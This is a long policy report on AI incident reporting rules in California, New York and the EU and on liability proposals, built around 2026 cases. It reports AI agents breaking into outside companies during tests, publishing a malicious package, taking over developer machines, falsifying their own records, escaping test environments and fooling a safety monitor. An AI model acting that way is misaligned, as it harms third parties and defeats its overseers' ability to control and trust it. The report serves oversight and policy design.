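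Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm has occurred. If a foreign state copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody had been hurt or a catastrophe had followed. Yet a regulator most needs to know about the theft itself during a pause. The law is this narrow partly because of amendments in September 2025, which limited some categories to actual harm and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

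A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. But neither the developer nor Cal OES has to warn the organisation whose systems a model entered, or other developers who might make the same mistake.

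The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the Act if they don't. For any company that can be fined, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

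The Act protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed protection for contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the remaining protections as much weaker than the Act's supporters claimed. Covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the Act would not clearly have covered any disclosures to METR by the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

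### Why the July attack did not count

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

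The official's reading is defensible, but whether the deception trigger applied is open to argument. The agents had falsified parts of their own records, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The Act leaves the developer to judge first whether this showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A company that wants to avoid reporting can usually find a reasonable argument for not doing so.

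OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to define serious incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the break-ins of 2026, but not cases where agents take over the developer's own machines, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. A warning would have been most useful at that earlier stage, so the definition should include such takeovers.

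### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report some events that showed only an increased risk of critical harm, such as a serious failure of a developer's controls. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law.

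New York's main improvement on California is speed, since developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The department can also write detailed rules, which might clarify which incidents must be reported. But the final act has no whistleblower protections or compulsory outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

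In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta refused to sign, and developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. California allows a developer to amend its first report but doesn't require updates.

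| Rules | In force | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Injury after a loss of control or access to weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
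| | | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The American laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, though an order can't by itself repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would also override them. Congress has passed neither, so California's law remains in force and New York's is still due to start on time.

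California's emergency office may accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and according to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's regulator can also approve federal alternatives. A single national office would spare developers from sending several versions of the same report. But Congress could cancel the state requirements before a federal office is ready to receive reports. If that happened during a pause, the regulator deciding whether to lift it would lose its record of incidents.

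### How long disclosure took in 2026

Since the laws required so little, the public learned about most of the break-ins from the developers themselves or from the press.

| Incidents | When they happened | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 10 September |
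| Google, three | May | Probably late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents in unusual detail. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

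Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. On 10 September, Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported the fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed.

Google's models also guessed passwords and used credentials they found online to enter three companies' systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* published the story. Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, said it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google was among them, it waited about seven weeks to tell the public, although it did contact the organisations affected.

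Every deadline in the three sets of rules starts when the developer learns of an incident. A 72-hour limit might therefore have shortened Google's seven-week delay, but not the months before Anthropic looked. A reporting law needs to require developers to search their logs as well as set a deadline. Anthropic's second, much wider search suggests that developers could check their test records regularly.

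One company's disclosure can also lead to the discovery of break-ins elsewhere within days. OpenAI disclosed its attack on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and within another day it had found three incidents. It then told Irregular, which had built the faulty tests, and by the end of the month Irregular had notified the other affected developers. If Anthropic had found and shared the January incident in January, it might have prevented the rest, since all of its cases came from the same evaluation partner.

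Early reports can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 generally kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator that stopped investigating after the first report would have asked for better network settings but no changes to the model.

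The public cases are a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Others were serious, including a breach of an Australian government website and the posting of 53 ChatGPT users' images online.

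OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most capable models until it was "confident" that it had better safeguards and alignment. The pause covered only one company, which decided for itself when the condition was met. An outside authority with complete incident reports would have had some basis for checking that decision.

### One break-in under three laws

Take the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI. Anthropic identified the incident on Friday 24 July 2026.

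In California, Anthropic didn't have to report the incident to anyone. It injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception trigger doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. If the Act had covered break-ins, Anthropic would have had to report this one to the Office of Emergency Services by 8 August.

New York's act was not yet in force, but the answer would probably have been the same under it because its triggers are so similar. A qualifying incident would have had to be reported to the Department of Financial Services by 27 July.

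Under the European code, Anthropic arguably had to tell the AI Office by 29 July, because a model that steals credentials and uses them to enter a company's database has caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic could cite the Act's exemption for testing before release, although the code asks signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life. The Commission also couldn't impose fines until 2 August. Anthropic's July account mentions notifying Irregular, the organisations affected and PyPI, but no regulator.

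None of the three sets of rules would have required Anthropic to warn the security company. European data protection law requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, but these victims didn't know they had been breached. The simplest improvement to all three laws would be to require developers to tell the victim immediately, so that it can change its passwords.

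### What aviation does differently

American aviation has two reporting systems because regulators want both to punish dangerous conduct and to encourage people to admit mistakes. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report lesser problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs.

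The voluntary system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The faulty tests of 2026 spread in a similar way, as several developers used the same evaluator and none knew about the others' break-ins.

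The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to run the system, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who files within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the pilot has not had another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes aren't protected. The system has collected more than two million reports since NASA took over.

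An AI developer could report near misses to a technical body that has no power to fine it or refuse it a licence. That body would remove the company's name from the report and alert other developers within days. Developers would report break-ins, stolen weights and injuries to the licensing office, and would face penalties for late or false reports. A developer would still be liable for any harm it caused, but it would not lose or be denied a licence just for honestly reporting a failed safeguard.

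Removing names from reports protects pilots better than it would protect AI developers, because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, while an expert could often guess which of half a dozen developers had written a report. Developers also worry about lawsuits, which a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't prevent. And voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, a warning NASA attaches to its own figures. A regulator that wants to measure risk therefore needs compulsory reports as well.

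### A baseline before development resumes

The main reason to make incident reporting a condition for lifting a pause is to measure risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so a regulator could record how often they fail. When training resumed, the regulator could check whether newer models failed more often.

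A regulator can reliably detect a rise in serious incidents only if it receives enough reports. Suppose that these incidents happen independently, at an average of two a year, and the regulator raises an alarm when there are five or more in a year. It will have a false alarm in about one year in 20. If the true rate doubles to four, there will be five or more incidents in only 37% of years, so the regulator will usually miss the change. With an average of ten a year and an alarm at 16, false alarms are about as rare, but the regulator will detect a doubling in 84% of years. Most developers may never have an incident that meets California's triggers, so a regulator that relies on them could wait a decade to learn anything. It needs reports of near misses, which are common enough to show whether the rate is changing.

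It also needs to know how many tests the developers ran. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test of Mythos 5 was nine in 43. These rates come from different models and set-ups, so they don't measure the same thing, but the raw counts alone would make the two results look almost equal. If a developer halves its testing, its incident count will roughly halve too, even though its models are no safer.

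Reporting rules may discourage testing, because a developer that expects trouble for every incident has a reason to run fewer tests. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found evidence of the break-ins. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that the company restarted outside testing about a month later, with stricter safeguards. Stopping was sensible, but a developer could claim to stop for the same reason when it wants to avoid finding more problems. The regulator should therefore set a minimum amount of testing, require developers to report the number of runs, and penalise concealment more heavily than failure. SB 53 rightly fines developers for not reporting an incident rather than for having one.

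Vague triggers are easier to fix. The rules could include a short list of events that must be reported even if nobody is hurt: a model enters an outside system without permission, weights leave the developer's control, an agent takes over the machines that run or monitor it, or somebody finds that an agent has altered its own records. Staff can recognise each of these without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The list will miss some new kinds of failure, so the regulator should be able to add to it without waiting for the legislature.

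A short list would also keep minor reports from overwhelming the office. Developers could report listed events within 72 hours and send everything else as quarterly totals, with a few examples of each type. Even 30,000 reports, at half an hour each, would take only 15,000 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight people. Deciding which reports to investigate takes far more skill. AI tools can help sort them, but they can also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

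Reports can contain details that help attackers, such as an unpatched flaw or a way around a safeguard. Keeping them confidential helps, but an office that collects such details from every developer becomes an attractive target for spies. The first report should therefore explain what happened without including working attack code, which investigators can examine on the developer's premises. Too much secrecy is also harmful, because if only an emergency office in Sacramento receives a warning about a faulty test, other developers won't know to stop using it. The office could send developers a short technical warning within days and publish a fuller account once the affected organisations have repaired their systems.

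The Australian case raises the harder question of who should be told. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, it can look like espionage, and that government may not wait for an annual summary. A US–China hotline for AI incidents is meant to prevent such misunderstandings, but older arrangements show that having a line is not enough. The two countries agreed on a hotline for cybercrime disputes in 2015, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI hotline would need named technical staff on both sides, a list of events that require one government to call the other, and regular test calls.

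Under-reporting is the objection that matters most for lifting a pause, because a licensing office that receives no reports can't tell whether the models are safe or developers are failing to report incidents. The office can find out by checking the logs. Suppose outside evaluators search a random sample of a developer's transcripts and find 20 reportable events, 15 of which the developer had reported. The developer is then reporting about three-quarters of the events such a search can find. The office could require every developer to report at least 90% over a full year before it lets anyone resume training.

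## Liability: the suits against OpenAI and proposals for strict liability

Liability law, unlike incident reporting, compensates the people harmed. It makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and a developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent failures that no inspector has thought of. Between June and November 2026, at least eleven US states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. The suits will test how far existing law covers such harm. But a court can collect only what a company has, so lawsuits can't fully compensate victims when the damages exceed that amount.

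### What a claimant must prove

Most claims over accidents are for negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused damage. Under product liability, the claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury. American courts usually treat a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

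For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, the law imposes strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

| Basis of the claim | What the claimant must prove | Does taking great care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty, carelessness, cause and damage | Yes |
| Product liability | A product, a defect, cause and damage | Only if the product ends up safe enough |
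| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity, cause and the kind of damage that makes it dangerous | No |

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, it could try to prove negligence by pointing out that OpenAI carried on testing after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. Product liability would be a poor fit, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove negligence, but the traditional rule covers physical harm, and these agents took data and logins. A legislature would probably have to extend the rule to cover break-ins.

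The choice of rule also affects how much a developer spends on safety. A company that is liable only for negligence can stop adding precautions once it has enough to satisfy a court, and the public bears the remaining risk. Judges can tell whether a company skipped a standard test, but they are much worse at judging whether it should have trained a smaller model or spent another year on research. Under strict liability, the company also pays for the harm its precautions fail to prevent, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those a court would not have required.

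### The states' case against OpenAI

Florida sued first, in a complaint dated 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) brought ten claims against OpenAI, nine of them also against Sam Altman personally. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In Florida, public nuisance covers harm to public health or annoyance to the community.

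Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm and violence that led to several deaths, and that it caused addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. The state also accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit. It wants damages, court orders against these practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the trade practices act. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, these penalties could reach $10 billion.

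On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits rely mainly on consumer protection statutes. Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (Carolino 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Texas sued on 23 October, again under consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

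The suits also cover the break-ins. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. California, which sued in mid-November, seems to focus more on how OpenAI builds its models. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general saying the company "endangered the public".

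OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and is still improving them. It says it reviewed its misaligned models and found nothing close to the July attack, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the incidents may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, so the states' complaints may be out of date in that respect. The states reply that nobody has shown the newer version to be safer.

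OpenAI has set out its legal defence more fully in private suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. One victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

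In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let a mother go ahead with her suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. At that early stage of the case, the judge rejected the argument that a chatbot isn't a product, treating the app as one for her claims about its design but not for those about the ideas it expressed. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling.

None of the states' suits has reached trial. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

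### A pause by court order

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. Among other things, it would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This would be a conditional pause on one company. In support, Florida cites OpenAI's own calls for limits, saying "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it favours policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

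A judge who granted the request would have to decide, without technical staff, which guardrails were good enough and who counted as independent. OpenAI could also object that one state's court was controlling research in another state. But a court can act within weeks on evidence of harm, while a new federal department might take years to open. An injunction could therefore halt research in an emergency, with a regulator later deciding when it could restart.

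### What the suits can show about catastrophe

The suits may produce evidence that a voluntary audit would not. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question managers under oath, so a trial could show whether OpenAI's leaders overrode warnings from their safety staff. A firm ruling that a chatbot is a product would also help people injured by later models.

However, the suits won't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Florida argues that ChatGPT is defective partly because OpenAI and Altman have said AI could cause human extinction, a danger that Florida says outweighs any benefit. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". But a jury could find ChatGPT defective because of its advice on self-harm without considering either claim. Courts also award damages mainly for harm that has already happened.

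Consumer protection law is also a poor fit for the largest risks. It protects people who bought or used a product, but a pathogen or a cyberattack would mostly hurt people who had never used the model. It also punishes false reassurance, so a developer that openly called its model dangerous would be better defended against a charge of deception, even if the model were no safer. Florida's use of executives' warnings as evidence against them may discourage other executives from voicing their concerns.

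A settlement could end the cases before any court decides these questions. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children, which ended a trial over social media addiction and settled the claims of nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI might protect many teenagers, but it would leave the law on dangerous models unclear.

### Training as an abnormally dangerous activity

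The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024) recommended a statute imposing strict liability for developing any general-purpose system trained with more than about 10^25 operations, or one of equivalent ability. Developers of systems trained with roughly 10^23 to 10^25 operations would be presumed negligent if their system caused harm, unless they proved that they had taken reasonable care.

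The institute bases its argument on the existing legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage. A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be severe, so a nuclear power plant qualifies even though an accident is unlikely. The institute reasons that AI companies' own executives have foreseen a catastrophe, that nobody can remove the risk from systems that behave in ways their makers don't expect, and that only a handful of companies can afford to train such systems.

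The argument that frontier AI is not in common usage has weakened since 2024. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier, and using the resulting models is now an everyday activity. A court might still hold that training a frontier model is rare even though using one is common, much as few people make the explosives that many builders use. It would be safer for a legislature to write strict liability into a statute that lists the harms it covers.

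The institute also wants joint and several liability. An injured person could recover the full amount from the developer, the company offering the model or the company that built it into a product, and the defendants would then divide the cost among themselves. This helps a victim who can't tell which company made the mistake, but a small firm that contributed little to the harm could have to pay the full amount if it is the only one with money left.

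### A firm that cannot pay

Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $20 billion a year. If the company could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $2 billion a year. Because it bears only a tenth of the expected harm, it gains financially only from precautions that prevent at least $10 of expected harm for each $1 they cost. It also has no financial reason to prefer a $200 billion disaster to a $2 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

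Suppose better containment would cost $5 billion a year and halve the risk. The public would avoid $10 billion a year in harm, twice the cost. The company would save only $1 billion in expected liability, so it wouldn't buy the containment.

| Rule | The company's expected yearly cost | What it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Strict liability and $300 billion of compulsory insurance | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
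| Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| A licence that requires the containment | $1 billion, plus $5 billion for containment | It has no choice |

The insurance figures assume that the premium equals the expected payout and falls when the company reduces the risk. Insurance narrows the gap but doesn't make the containment worth buying. The company's own money and its insurance would have to total $1 trillion to do that, because half a per cent of $1 trillion is $5 billion. The policy would have to cover $800 billion of this. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

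A licence solves the problem without requiring anyone to have $2 trillion, because the regulator makes containment a condition of operating. But the regulator has to know that the containment exists and works. A company has more reason to find a cheaper or better precaution when it has to pay for the harm. A licence is therefore the better tool for known precautions, and liability is better for those that only the developer can discover.

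### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Insurance adds to liability a second company that has money at risk and can refuse to cover a careless developer. But AI developers may not be able to find an insurer. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom told a panel in February that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI.

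Insurers had the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s, when there had been almost no accidents on which to base a premium. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, requires the operator of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to around $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate for any damage above it.

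The shared pool gives each nuclear operator a stake in its rivals' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants. Frontier developers might do the same if each had to help pay for the others' disasters. But if every member contributes equally, a careless member pays no more than a careful one, so an AI pool should charge more to members whose models are more dangerous or whose audits go badly.

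The cap is harder to defend. It made private investment in reactors possible but shifted the risk of the worst accidents to the public. Removing the cap doesn't solve this by itself. Japan put no limit on an operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the government had to rescue the operator so that it could keep paying.

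### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some AI risks are uninsurable because the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for or would destroy the legal system that might order payment. He proposes that courts charge developers for these risks before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages on top of compensation in smaller cases where the developer could easily have caused a much larger disaster.

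In the worked example, the company escapes liability for $18 billion of expected harm each year. If it causes enough smaller accidents of the same kind for courts to reach two judgments a year, each judgment should carry $18 billion ÷ 2 = $9 billion in punitive damages. If containment halves both the number of these accidents and the risk of catastrophe, the company saves $9 billion in punitive damages and $1 billion in ordinary liability. This equals the $10 billion the public would gain, so the company now buys the containment.

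The size of each award depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the true chance is 0.1%, each award should be $900 million instead of $9 billion, and a jury has no reliable way to choose between the two. Weil's method also does not cover a dangerous model that fails without warning, because it needs smaller accidents that resemble the large one. Since the awards are for visible mistakes, a company could reduce what it pays by preventing those without making a catastrophe any less likely.

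American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that restriction. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the July break-in had cost Hugging Face $5 million, punitive damages would generally be limited to about $45 million, far below $9 billion. A legislature might get around the limit by requiring a regulatory fee to be paid to the state for each near miss. An expert agency could set the fee instead of a jury, without a lawsuit.

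### Certificates and the presumption of care

Under a gentler proposal from Fathom, the government would define outcomes, such as child safety and control over AI systems, and authorise private verifiers to test whether a developer achieves them. A certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, so anyone who sued it would need evidence strong enough to overcome that presumption. Digital Watch reports that Mansbach also expects certificates to make developers easier to insure and more attractive to customers, much as a safety mark helps to sell electrical goods.

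A presumption of care for certified developers would give them a reason to welcome outside testing before Congress requires it, but only under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, a developer is liable however careful it was, so the presumption wouldn't help it. A country that adopts the Future of Life Institute's strict liability rule for frontier models could instead reward certified developers with lower insurance premiums, and keep the presumption for smaller systems.

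A safe harbour could reward paperwork rather than safety, especially if developers can pick a lenient verifier. The presumption should lapse when the developer makes a major change, learns of a failure that the tests missed, or withholds information from the verifier. It should also cover only the dangers that the verifier tested for, so a child-safety certificate shouldn't protect a developer whose agents break into a hospital's computer systems.

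### Europe changes its product law

The European Union adopted one of two proposed changes to its liability rules. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people sue careless suppliers and users of AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the system's output. The member states and the European Parliament never agreed on it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

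The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which removes the defence that OpenAI is using in Florida. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only a defect, damage and a link between them. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The court must also presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. These presumptions help the injured person, unlike Fathom's, which helps the developer.

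The directive is less suited to frontier risks. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but excludes property used only for work. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The Future of Life Institute regards such unpredictable failures as the main reason for strict liability. Because the directive covers only new products, models already in use when a pause began could remain under the older rules.

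### Proof, delay, open models and innovation

Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice might have done the same without it, and the victim of an attack may not know which model was used. Good logs help if the claimant can get them. In 1980, California's Supreme Court ruled that women harmed by the drug DES could recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. A similar rule for AI would be crude, since the developer with the most users may have the safest model. It would be fairer to presume that a developer's model caused the harm when the developer has failed to keep proper logs, and this would also give developers a reason to keep them.

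Courts are also slow. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court reduced the award to about $500 million in 2008. In 19 years a frontier developer could train dozens of models, merge with another company or disappear. Compulsory insurance and a fund that pays quickly would protect victims better than a lawsuit. None of these would help after a catastrophe that left no working courts or insurers, so liability can't be the main defence against the worst outcomes.

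Developers that publish their models' weights earn little or nothing from later uses and have no control over them, so full strict liability would probably end the publication of capable models. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects volunteers and universities but could also exempt a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute would require developers to take all reasonable measures to prevent others from retraining a published model for illegal purposes, and to pay for harm that results if they don't. This is close to a negligence standard and seems about right for models below the frontier. A company that publishes a frontier model imposes a permanent risk on everyone and should carry insurance for it.

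Critics of strict liability worry that it will drive useful products off the market. Developers don't capture all the benefits of AI, such as a faster cure for a disease, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage worthwhile development. The concern is real, since several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines after a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress shielded vaccine makers from most suits and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured families without proof of fault. Legislators could reduce the same risk for AI by limiting strict liability to serious harms from frontier models and leaving ordinary chatbot mistakes to negligence and product law.

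### What to settle before a restart

A government can require money for damages to be in place before training resumes, even though it can't test in advance how liability would work in a catastrophe. Each developer could have to show a signed insurance policy for a set amount and a contract that commits it to an industry pool. Lawmakers would have to pass the strict liability rule first, because insurers can't price the risk until it's clear who would be liable.

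The price would also indicate how likely insurers think a catastrophe is. If they charged $3 billion a year for a policy that pays $300 billion after a catastrophe, they would be putting the yearly chance at no more than about 1%, since part of the premium covers their costs and profit. They could be badly wrong, because they have no past catastrophes to learn from. But they would lose their own money if they charged too little, so they would have reason to read the auditors' reports closely. If no insurer would sell the policy at any price, the licensing office should find out why before it lets the developer start training.

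## How the six depend on one another, and whether they would be enough

A gap in one of the six institutions weakens the others. An insurer pricing a catastrophe policy, for example, would rely on auditors' reports, and the auditors would rely on the developer's logs. A government could therefore finish five of the six and still have little protection. Even with all six working well, the pause could end too soon if nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe.

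### Who builds each one, and how to tell that it works

| Institution | When it acts | Who has to run it | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before training or release | A government | It has published a full decision on a real model |
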